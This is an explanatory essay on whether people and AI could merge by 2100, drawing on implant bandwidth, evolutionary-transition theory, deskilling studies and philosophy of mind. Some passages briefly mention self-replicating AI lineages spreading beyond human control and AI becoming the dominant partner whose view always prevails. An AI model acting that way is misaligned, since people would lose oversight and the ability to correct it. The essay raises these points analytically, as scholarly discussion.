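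words per minute × 5 × 1 ÷ 60,

or the number of words per minute divided by 12.

The table applies this formula to several channels. The average typing speed comes from a study of 168,000 volunteers, reported in The New York Times (2024), and Harrell's speed before the implant comes from The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*. The last row assumes a language model that writes 75 words per second, which is ordinary for a commercial system, though speeds vary widely.

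| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell typing with head movements | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Harrell's implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking | 160 | 13 |
| Language model | 4,500 | 375 |

The best implant is therefore about as fast as an average typist and roughly a third as fast as talking. This is a ninefold gain for Harrell, but people who can speak would communicate with a machine faster by talking into a microphone.

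Figures in bits per second can mislead when people calculate them differently. The faster user of the finger-typing system produces 110 characters per minute, or 1.8 bits per second by the formula above. If all 30 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.9 bits, and the same typing would equal 9 bits per second. Neuralink says that several of its users have matched the 8 to 10 bits per second it gives for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one has exceeded 10. But its test involves clicking on squares in a grid, where every square is equally hard to predict, so the scores can't be compared directly with a figure for Harrell's sentences. Estimates for speech also vary, and Angle's is about 40 bits per second, largely because the method he uses treats language as less predictable.

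Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so the language model in the last row of the table writes roughly ten times faster than a person can read. This points to a different bottleneck, the person's reading speed, because the text already reaches the eye quickly enough.

### Is thinking the bottleneck?

Zheng and Meister argue that nearly all human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They also looked at feats in which people mainly take in information, since typing and speech could be limited only by how fast fingers and tongues move.

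In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. Tommy Cherry, who held the record, looked at his for 5.5 seconds:

65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits per second.

A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The record holder for memorising ones and zeros learned 1,467 digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so people use roughly one bit in every hundred million that they receive.

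If the limit lies in thinking, a faster channel would help little. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with his computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, suspects that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

A laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that people can select what matters at a rate of 3 to 4 bits per second. The experiment varied how uncertain a display was and how briefly people saw it, and the estimate is based on the number of correct answers. The task needed little movement, so slow fingers are unlikely to explain the result.

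The estimate of 10 bits per second is loose, however. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* found that when people followed a moving target, they processed more information per second as the task got harder, which counts against a single fixed rate. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who spoke to The New York Times, objected that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk or trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, he said, although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection doesn't help Musk much, because few people want to merge with AI to share these unconscious signals.

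Musk's case would be stronger with evidence of a fast stream of thought that never becomes behaviour. Jiang says such a stream could exist and that its size is still an open empirical question. All the records above depend on what people later did with their hands or voices, so a thought that never affected behaviour would not count. Still, a memory champion has every reason to use a faster stream if she has one. People also seem to follow only one train of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be much smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that why they can't is "a deep mystery".

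Angle accepts that decisions are slow but thinks fast interfaces are still worth building. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw expresses one bit. A paralysed player could get the same score by telling a robot "left" or "right", but most of the fun would be gone. This is a good argument for giving patients rich sensation and control, though Angle has a commercial interest in making it. It doesn't show that people could send thoughts to an AI any faster.

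Better implants can also gather more signals than their users mean to send. Jiang points out that a word may be active in the brain when a person is reading silently, weighing up several phrases or trying not to say it. Somebody has to decide which words count as a message. Harrell does this by checking a sentence before he sends it, but he can only check at human speed. Software that predicts words can reduce the work, as it does on a phone, but if it sends words he never approved, they are no longer clearly his.

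People can control a great deal through a slow channel. "Book the usual table" is only four words long, but it is enough if the listener already knows the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. An AI that knew its user well could do a lot with instructions sent at 10 bits per second, and a single bit, a yes or no, is enough to settle whether a company signs a merger. The low rate therefore limits how much people can tell an AI more than how important their instructions can be. It also means that a person could approve only a small part of what a fast AI did.

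Kurzweil's plan avoids some of this because he wants to expand the brain itself as well as its connection to the machine. If computers really worked as extra layers of the neocortex, the old speed limit might not apply to the enlarged brain. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, presents a simple model of the difficulty. In it, the machine's processing is unlimited, but information can't flow between brain and machine faster than the brain can handle, which limits how much a person can genuinely consent to. The model assumes this flow limit without demonstrating it. Kitamura suggests raising the limit by adding laboratory-grown brain tissue, which would be considerably more alarming than an implant.

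### The cable between the hemispheres

The brain already has a fast link between two thinking parts. The corpus callosum, a thick band of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, joins the left and right hemispheres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. If every fibre did the same, the total would be

200,000,000 × 10 = 2 billion bits per second.

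The true figure is surely lower because many neurons carry overlapping information, but the gap is still enormous. Harrell's implant has one electrode for about every 780,000 of these fibres. Neuralink's has 1,024 electrodes, or one for about every 200,000. The fibres also carry signals in both directions, and they grew along with the hemispheres they connect, so each hemisphere had years to learn what the other's signals meant. An AI system and an adult brain would start without those years of learning.

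This comparison partly supports Musk, who could be right that merging needs high bandwidth, though not because typing is slow. A person whose hemispheres exchange perhaps a billion bits per second still types at 10, so slow behaviour doesn't prove that a slow link is enough to join two thinkers. A telephone is enough for telling an AI what to write, but sharing half-formed perceptions and memories before they become words, as the hemispheres do, might take millions of times more bandwidth. Even a link that fast might not produce one mind.

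### What would have to happen by 2100

Merging through implants would first require a safe device that can both read and write brain activity, in the areas that handle ideas as well as those that handle movement. Current speech implants only read, and successful writing has mostly involved the senses. Better electrodes alone might not bring such a device much closer, because engineers would also have to learn what patterns of activity to write.

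Healthy people would then have to want the device, and regulators would have to approve it for them. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection. Harrell accepted those risks and went from communicating at about 6 words per minute to 56. A healthy volunteer who took the same risks would get a channel much slower than her own voice. She would need some other benefit that a phone couldn't provide, and no trial has shown one so far. Devices outside the skull would make the decision easier if they could pick up enough detail.

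The implants would also have to last. Harrell's record covers nearly two years at home, and a few research participants have had working electrodes for more than five. Someone who got an implant at 20 might need it to work for sixty years, or need several operations to replace it. The manufacturer would also have to stay in business. Zheng and Meister note that the major makers of the early retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

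Mass adoption would be a huge undertaking even if all of that worked. Speech implants still need a lot of equipment and specialist support, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). Reaching a billion people in thirty years would take about 33 million operations a year, and robots would probably have to do nearly all of the work. Neuralink already uses a robot to insert its threads.

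There is enough time for this if nothing goes badly wrong. If a safe two-way device existed by 2045 and doctors then followed healthy volunteers for twenty years, mass adoption could start in 2065, leaving 35 years until 2100. AI might shorten the engineering, though probably not the follow-up.

Even if there is time for all four steps by 2100, they may not all succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Nobody knows the right figures, but someone could reasonably think each step is likely to succeed and still expect the whole sequence to fail.

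## Could dependence on AI make people and machines one unit without implants?

People and AI might merge without implants if people came to rely on AI so heavily that neither could exist without the other. Two microbes merged in a similar way well over a billion years ago. One began living inside the other, and their descendants now form a single cell. In September 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in the journal PNAS that growing dependence could eventually do something similar to people and AI.

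The result would be an evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its organisation, so that natural selection acts on it as a whole. A honeybee colony qualifies, because colonies differ from one another and produce daughter colonies that resemble them. A crowd on a railway platform doesn't qualify even if its members cooperate, because it doesn't produce new crowds that inherit its organisation.

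### How two microbes became one cell

The two microbes were an archaeon and a bacterium, and each could originally live and reproduce alone. The bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes and became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. A mitochondrion can no longer live by itself, and it reaches the next generation only if the cell reproduces. All animals, plants and fungi are made of these cells.

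When separate individuals become one unit, biologists call the change a major evolutionary transition. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of the PNAS article, which gives other examples, such as single cells becoming many-celled organisms. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, selection must come to act mainly on the larger unit, and the parts must lose the ability to reproduce independently. Close cooperation isn't enough, since bakers, for example, depend on farmers but can have children without them.

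Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread throughout society's institutions, advising people, mediating between them and learning from them. It would become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", in a passage quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). People would supply energy and reproduce, while AI would handle information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea "still speculative".

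The comparison with the microbes is imperfect because the archaeon and the bacterium had separate ancestors, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that a transition could also begin with something a lineage itself had produced, and he calls this an autogenic transition.

A lineage can produce a new evolving population from within. A facial cancer in Tasmanian devils began as one animal's own cells, but it now passes from devil to devil and has evolved separately for many generations. It still harms its hosts. In experiments with bacteria, however, mutant cells that exploited simple groups ended up helping to found new groups, so a lineage that arises from within can also become part of how a larger unit reproduces. Most things that lineages produce neither become separate evolving populations nor take on a role in a larger unit's reproduction.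 Language and tools, for example, transformed human evolution without changing the units that natural selection acts on.

### Three ways AI could join the human lineage

Rainey describes three routes. In the first, AI doesn't reproduce. Companies retrain and update their systems, which persist and change the conditions in which people live and raise children. He thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. Selection might then favour people who work well with AI. In a borderline case, institutions would let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Rainey sees this as a step towards a transition but still largely outside it, because the person and AI would not reproduce as a unit.

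In the second route, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. People could then form lasting partnerships with them, much as the archaeon did with the bacterium. The AI lineages might develop interests that conflict with people's, so each side would need ways to punish a bad partner or choose a better one. Rainey (2023) warned in the magazine Max Planck Research that self-replicating AI could spread rapidly beyond human control.

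In the third route, parents would pass on to each child an AI system shaped by their own years of using it, and the child would adapt it and pass it on in turn. Nobody would have to alter human genes; the system would only need to reach children as reliably as genes do. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

A human-AI combination would reproduce as a unit if AI lineages became bound to people, or if children inherited their parents' AI. Long-lived AI that only surrounded people would change who had children without creating any human-AI offspring. The distinction matters for the PNAS article because the hypothetical global system it describes doesn't replicate.

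### What a rule can do to bacteria

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) uses a laboratory experiment to show how an outside rule can make two partners evolve as a unit. Two researchers mixed red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked the 30 wells closest to yellow, the color of an equal mix. They started two new wells from each and discarded the rest.

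The green bacteria grew faster than the red ones. When the researchers picked wells at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. The mixtures survived when they picked the yellowest wells instead, because selection between the wells outweighed competition inside them.

This is good evidence that selection can preserve a partnership that would otherwise collapse, but not that the partners had become inseparable, because the researchers were still using their own equipment to reproduce the mixture. Rainey expects that with continued selection the bacteria would evolve to keep the mixture stable on their own, and mathematical models support this.

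For people, the outside rule could be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and have its contents copied onto their children's devices. Rainey wrote in 2023 that such transitions were "imminently realizable", because the copying is technically trivial. He also worried that a government or a religious group could add its own algorithms to what the children inherited.

### Does today's AI meet the conditions?

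Combinations of a person and an AI have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, and the inherited differences between them have to affect how many descendants each one leaves.

The first condition, variation, partly holds. People use different assistants, and some keep notes on their users. But millions of people share the same few models, so most of the variation comes from the people and their stored data. Nugen (2025) criticises the use of biological language to portray AI systems as separate, autonomous beings in *Darwin in the machine*. Her criticism applies here because it is hard to say where one person's AI ends. If a company runs one model for a hundred million customers, they all have largely the same "partner".

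Reproduction and inheritance are much weaker. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, but this is a loose kind of inheritance because a teenager can easily delete them all. AI products also change too quickly for it to work well. An assistant that a mother used at 30 will be obsolete by the time her daughter is 30. The daughter could still inherit the stored information, as Rainey suggests, but that would be more like inheriting a diary than a mind.

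AI may already affect who has children with whom. The Max Planck Institute lists partner choice among the things AI systems influence. But for natural selection to act on the combination of people and AI, the particular AI that people inherited would have to consistently affect how many children they had. An app that introduces two people doesn't do that unless its effects pass down to their children and affect the children's own families too.

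Rainey himself raises the objection that all this could apply to a hammer, since hammers affect survival, their designs evolve, and people pass them on. He replies that AI can learn from a person and respond immediately, so dependence could develop far more quickly. That is a real difference, but only in the speed of the process. Neither a hammer nor an AI system becomes part of a new individual unless something makes the combination reproduce.

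Rainey's 2026 paper sets out criteria by which biologists could recognise a transition, and today's AI clearly doesn't meet those criteria. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper doesn't predict that a transition will happen.

### Is there enough time before 2100?

Natural selection on families would be far too slow. If a generation lasts 28 years, about 2.6 generations fit between 2026 and 2100. The bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take 980 years.

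A standard formula from animal breeding shows how little could change in that time:

R = h² × S.

S is how far the parents of the next generation differ from the average person in some trait, h² is the share of that difference their children inherit, and R is the resulting change in the average. Suppose researchers scored dependence on AI from 0 to 100, parents scored four points above average, and their children inherited half of that difference. Average dependence would rise by two points per generation, or about five points by 2100. These figures are invented. A harsh law could speed up selection, but it would have to be very harsh to make people inseparable from AI within three generations.

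Dependence can spread much faster than natural selection works, because people copy their friends and colleagues as well as their parents. Smartphones became part of daily life in well under one generation. The short time left before 2100 is therefore a reason to doubt that natural selection will produce a new individual by then, but people could still become very deeply dependent on AI.

Businesses could multiply faster than humans reproduce. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, notes that most firms don't regularly produce offspring, because it costs a lot to train people and transfer a structure to a new organisation. AI agents could make this cheap. A firm whose routines and know-how were stored in its agents could copy them to another city, hire some staff, and so create a daughter firm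 much like itself. Firms that copied themselves well would replace those that didn't. If a firm could do this once a year, 74 generations could pass before 2100.

This is the most plausible version of the argument, although the results are purely theoretical and Schönfeldt calls them preliminary. Fast-food chains already copy themselves in a limited way, using a manual instead of agents. Rainey discusses the same possibility and expects such firms to select, train or keep people based on how well they follow the AI's routines.

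But the employees could still resign, and they would have children independently of the firm. The firm might evolve while its human members remained replaceable, which would be more like a bad job than like the origin of the complex cell. It would become more like the cell if people could no longer make a living outside such firms.

### Who would be in charge?

Rainey sees no reason in evolutionary theory to expect that people would be the senior partner in a union with AI, though they tend to assume so because they created it. Selection acts on a combination regardless of where its parts came from, and control goes to whichever part coordinates it best. People could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions reduced the parts' autonomy and produced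 more complex and stable forms.

That is reassuring if we consider the cell as a whole, but less so for a person who values making her own decisions, because she, unlike mitochondria, has preferences that could be frustrated.

An evolutionary individual also needn't be one reasoner. A bee colony evolves as a unit, but each forager finds its way to flowers with its own brain. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, that evolutionary and cognitive unity can each occur without the other. Shi ranks relations between people and AI on five levels, from using a tool to sharing a single system of memory and thought, and describes the top level as "not established". Shi also separates dependence from integration, noting that a navigation system can become indispensable to a driver and still be an external aid.

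So the kind of transition Rainey describes could happen without a merger in the strict sense, because someone in a human-AI lineage might still notice that her inherited assistant was wrong.

### Are people losing skills?

The most direct test of dependence is to take the AI away and see how people manage. Those who manage badly may have lost a skill, may be making less effort than they could, or may be unable to function without AI. Only the last of these resembles a biological merger, because people can relearn a skill or try harder, whereas a mitochondrion cannot live outside its cell.

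Evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed, also without AI, in the three months after.

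The comparison covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients in the second group.

A drop of six percentage points is large enough to worry patients, but the estimate is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It also notes that the procedures were not randomized. The patients and the season may have differed between the two periods. The doctors might also have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would mean they reduced their effort rather than lost skill.

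Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found a more encouraging result among trainees. Those who had learned with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those trained conventionally. The study followed only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for much of the difference. Still, the same tool could both teach beginners and make experienced doctors complacent.

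The strongest evidence on learning comes from a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an assistant similar to ChatGPT, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or only their usual materials. During practice, students with the ordinary assistant scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as that group.

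The students with the ordinary assistant failed to learn a skill in the first place, whereas a doctor who gets out of practice can probably relearn one. Dependence could deepen this way over several decades, because if a whole generation never learns a skill, there may eventually be nobody left to teach the next one. But the hint-giving tutor avoided most of the harm, so the outcome depends on how people design and use AI.

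### Or are they just trying less?

For the preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

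The study's main result shows only that people do less mental work when a machine writes for them, though news reports often presented it as evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it and the unaided writers got to use it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised writing unaided, but there were just nine of them, and they could still write an essay.

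Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what happens when people rely on AI that is sometimes wrong. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people accept the AI's answers with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or careful thought. The study's three experiments involved more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

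The participants solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer.

In the first experiment, people with an accurate AI assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without AI, while those with a faulty one scored about 15 points lower. The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment and with payment and feedback in the third.

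Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, those with the faulty assistant would presumably have scored about as well without AI as those who had none. They were able to solve more of the puzzles, so the 15-point loss reflects reduced effort, which should be easier to reverse than lost skill. For example, some designers have built interfaces that make people think before they accept advice.

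The experiments used GPT-4o, as The Algorithmic Bridge notes, and newer models make fewer mistakes on puzzles like these. Better AI could make surrender more common, since people have less reason to check an assistant that is nearly always right. But surrender isn't a merger either, because people who surrender contribute hardly any judgment of their own, like the consultants who handed GPT-4 the whole job.

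### What happens when ideas become more alike?

If people leave more of their thinking to the same few AI systems, their ideas may also become more similar. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get story ideas from an AI model. Other people rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

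*The sterile society* predicts that the effect will reinforce itself. AI systems learn which content gets attention, promote more of it, and then learn from the result, which gradually narrows the range of ideas people see. This theory hasn't been demonstrated for society as a whole. People might also get bored and look for something different, as they often do with music and clothes.

Convergence works against the evolutionary argument, even though it might look like a step towards one shared intelligence. Natural selection needs variation, and human-AI combinations will vary less if most people have similar ideas and use the same AI. At the extreme, a single worldwide system would have no rivals or offspring, so selection could not act on it.

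Bownds suggests that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of cultures and AI. That would preserve some variety, but there would be few competitors. Rainey also pointed out in 2023 that human societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce offspring colonies. One society can replace another without producing any offspring societies.

### When would people be unable to function apart?

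None of these studies found that people had become unable to do the task without AI. The Polish doctors still found adenomas, the Turkish students still answered exam questions, and the essay writers still wrote essays. But the experiments lasted from minutes to months, so they couldn't have detected changes that take a generation.

People could become unable to manage without AI even if human biology didn't change. Suppose hospitals rely on AI for fifty years, stop training doctors to work without it and throw away the old equipment. If the AI then failed, doctors couldn't help their patients much, however hard they tried. Unlike mitochondria, which can't recover their lost genes, people could eventually rebuild the lost knowledge, but many might die in the meantime. This kind of dependence is quite possible by 2100, and it doesn't require a law about what children inherit.

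But people already depend this heavily on farming and language, and nobody concludes that they form one reasoner with either. The world's eight billion people could not feed themselves without farming. Few could manage without language, which even passes reliably from parents to children.

Casey Harrell probably depends on AI to communicate more than almost anyone else, but he and his speech implant haven't become one reasoner, because he still corrects its mistakes.

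## When would a person and a machine count as one mind?

Philosophers have proposed other standards for what makes one mind, and some are much easier to meet than the strict definition of merging. By one well-known argument, even a paper notebook can be part of a person's mind.

The three standards that matter most for AI concern the role a tool plays in someone's thinking, the consistency of beliefs and aims, and conscious experience. Whether a person would still exist after merging with a machine is a separate question.

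### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. They imagine a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

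The extended mind thesis is that a tool used in the right way is part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers lead up to it with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to imagine a shape turned by 90 degrees and about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen by pressing a button, and they often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape instead, Clark and Chalmers would count that as thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

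Plenty of tools don't qualify. Four features of Otto's notebook make his case convincing:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically believes what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition, past conscious acceptance, is essential, because people may acquire some beliefs without it. A fast connection isn't essential. They imagine a woman called Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, and conclude that she still believes what she can recall. So even a slow connection such as a keyboard might be good enough.

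In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Such a person no longer sounds unusual, and somebody who asks a chatbot about everything easily meets the first two conditions. The fourth is mostly missing, because Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for thinking with generative AI, which they place between creation that a person steers from within and more familiar extended processes.

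The condition of automatic belief causes more trouble. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, cite a later version from Clark, in which users don't usually scrutinize information from the tool as they would other people's opinions. A user who checks a chatbot's answers is therefore treating it as an adviser. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments who accepted a faulty assistant's answers came closer to having an extended mind. On this view, the wrong answers they accepted were their own false beliefs, like that of a second Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and walked there.

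In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, so working with AI continues an old habit. He also recommends "cognitive hygiene", which means learning when to trust these systems and when to doubt them. This is good advice, but someone who follows it closely will have less of an extended mind if the standard is automatic belief. Clark could reply that people sometimes doubt their own memories too, as when they go back to check that the oven is off.

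A two-way implant could meet every condition except perhaps the fourth. If a fact supplied by AI came to mind just as a memory does, the user would probably believe it without questioning it. Clark and Chalmers quote a science fiction novel whose narrator has such a link and wonders, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" Zhang can't check what the system contributed without knowing which thoughts came from it.

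But being part of someone's mind is different from forming one mind with them. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could play the notebook's role, and mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered names for him but still had a mind of her own. The parts of an extended mind also needn't resemble each other. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark's view that the inner and outer contributions are typically "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". Wilson and Clark mean that the two parts do different jobs, which doesn't guarantee that the combination outperforms the better part alone. So a person could have an extended mind and still divide the work with a machine that reasons quite differently, much as the partnership view recommends.

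### Can a pencil think?

Adams and Aizawa open their criticism with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a close connection between two things doesn't make one part of the other. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for instance, but they aren't parts of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake of inferring parthood from connection the coupling-constitution fallacy, and think Clark commits it when he concludes from Otto's use of the notebook that it is part of Otto's mind.

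The joke is weaker than the serious point, because no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, so a notebook could be part of a thinking system without thinking itself. Clark answered the objection in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017) also defended the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. Still, its supporters need some way to decide which connected things count as part of a mind, or Otto's might include his reading glasses.

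Adams and Aizawa would decide by the kind of process involved. They think cognition requires content that doesn't depend on anybody's agreement. A thought about a tree needs no agreement to be about a tree, whereas a stop sign and the ink in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and present their view as the best reading of the evidence so far.

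Adams and Aizawa argued that electronic devices process information differently from brains, citing the fact that personal computers, mobile phones and DVD players couldn't handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions or do the brain's job in driving a car. Computers now do all three. They may do so in a very different way, so the argument could survive, but it can no longer rely on a list of things that only brains can do.

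The point about agreement is also harder to apply to a language model than to a notebook. People agreed on what the words in the model's training text mean, but nobody assigned meanings to the billions of numbers inside the model. Adams and Aizawa use a similar fact about neurons to argue that the content of thoughts does not depend on convention.

Putting the AI inside the skull wouldn't settle the dispute. Clark and Chalmers judge a tool by its role, and Adams and Aizawa judge it by the kind of process it carries out. Each pair should therefore reach the same verdict on a chip in the head as on one in a pocket, if both chips did the same work.

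### One set of beliefs and aims

A woman who believes both that a shop closes at five and that it is open at six has made a mistake and ought to fix it. If she believes one and her husband believes the other, neither is being inconsistent. This difference is central to the American philosopher Carol Rovane's account of persons (1997). Rovane holds that a person exists where there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means bringing a set of beliefs and aims into one consistent whole.

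The number of persons then needn't match the number of human beings. Rovane (2006) argues in *Why do individuals matter?* that several people could form a single "group person", and that one human being could contain several persons, like Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. She accepts that neither may ever have happened outside fiction, but thinks people who work on something together achieve a degree of the same unity.

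Rovane sets aside "rational automata" in that essay, along with God and angels, so the application to AI isn't hers. It is still a natural application, because full rational unity comes close to merging in the strict sense. If a person and a machine shared one point of view, a clash between their answers would be a contradiction within it, rather than a disagreement between two separate parties who could agree to differ.

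Some philosophers think that whole organisations already act as single agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit and gives three conditions for agency. An agent has something like beliefs about how things are, has something like desires about how they should be, and can act on its beliefs in pursuit of its desires. Companies can meet these conditions. List argues that economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to think they really are agents. The pedestrians on a street don't form a single agent, and neither do workers on strike, because they still act as individuals even when they cooperate.

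Voting alone can't make a group's judgments consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. All three agree that he does if, and only if, the contract was valid and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Owes damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other, as List shows with an abstract version of the case. The court could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third answer from the results. The builder would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he owes nothing.

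A person and an AI system can run into something similar when they divide the work. Suppose a café owner should raise her prices (R) if, and only if, her regulars would accept it (P) and her rent is about to go up (Q):

R ↔ (P ∧ Q).

The owner is sure of P but doubts Q. The AI has analysed the lease and is sure of Q but rates P as unlikely. Judging alone, each would decide against raising prices. If the owner has the final say about her regulars and the AI has the final say about the rent, the pair accepts both P and Q, which commits it to raising prices.

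The pair would then have a view that neither the owner nor the AI held alone, but their separate views would still exist, and anyone could compare them. List accepts that a group can act as one agent even when its members disagree deeply, so forming a group agent doesn't amount to merging. A merger in the strict sense would also require the owner's private doubts about the rent to disappear.

Ordinary chatbot use doesn't meet even the weaker standard. The chatbot has no stake in the café and may give a rival the opposite advice. An AI agent that kept the owner's accounts, stored her aims and placed her orders would come closer. List's conditions might already fit the owner and agent together about as well as they fit a small firm.

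A two-way implant could help a person and an AI find and fix contradictions quickly. It wouldn't guarantee consistency, since the parts of an ordinary brain are already well connected and people still have conflicting intentions. The pair would also need a way to decide whose view prevails when they disagree. If the AI's always did, they might be perfectly consistent only because the person's opinions no longer affected the result.

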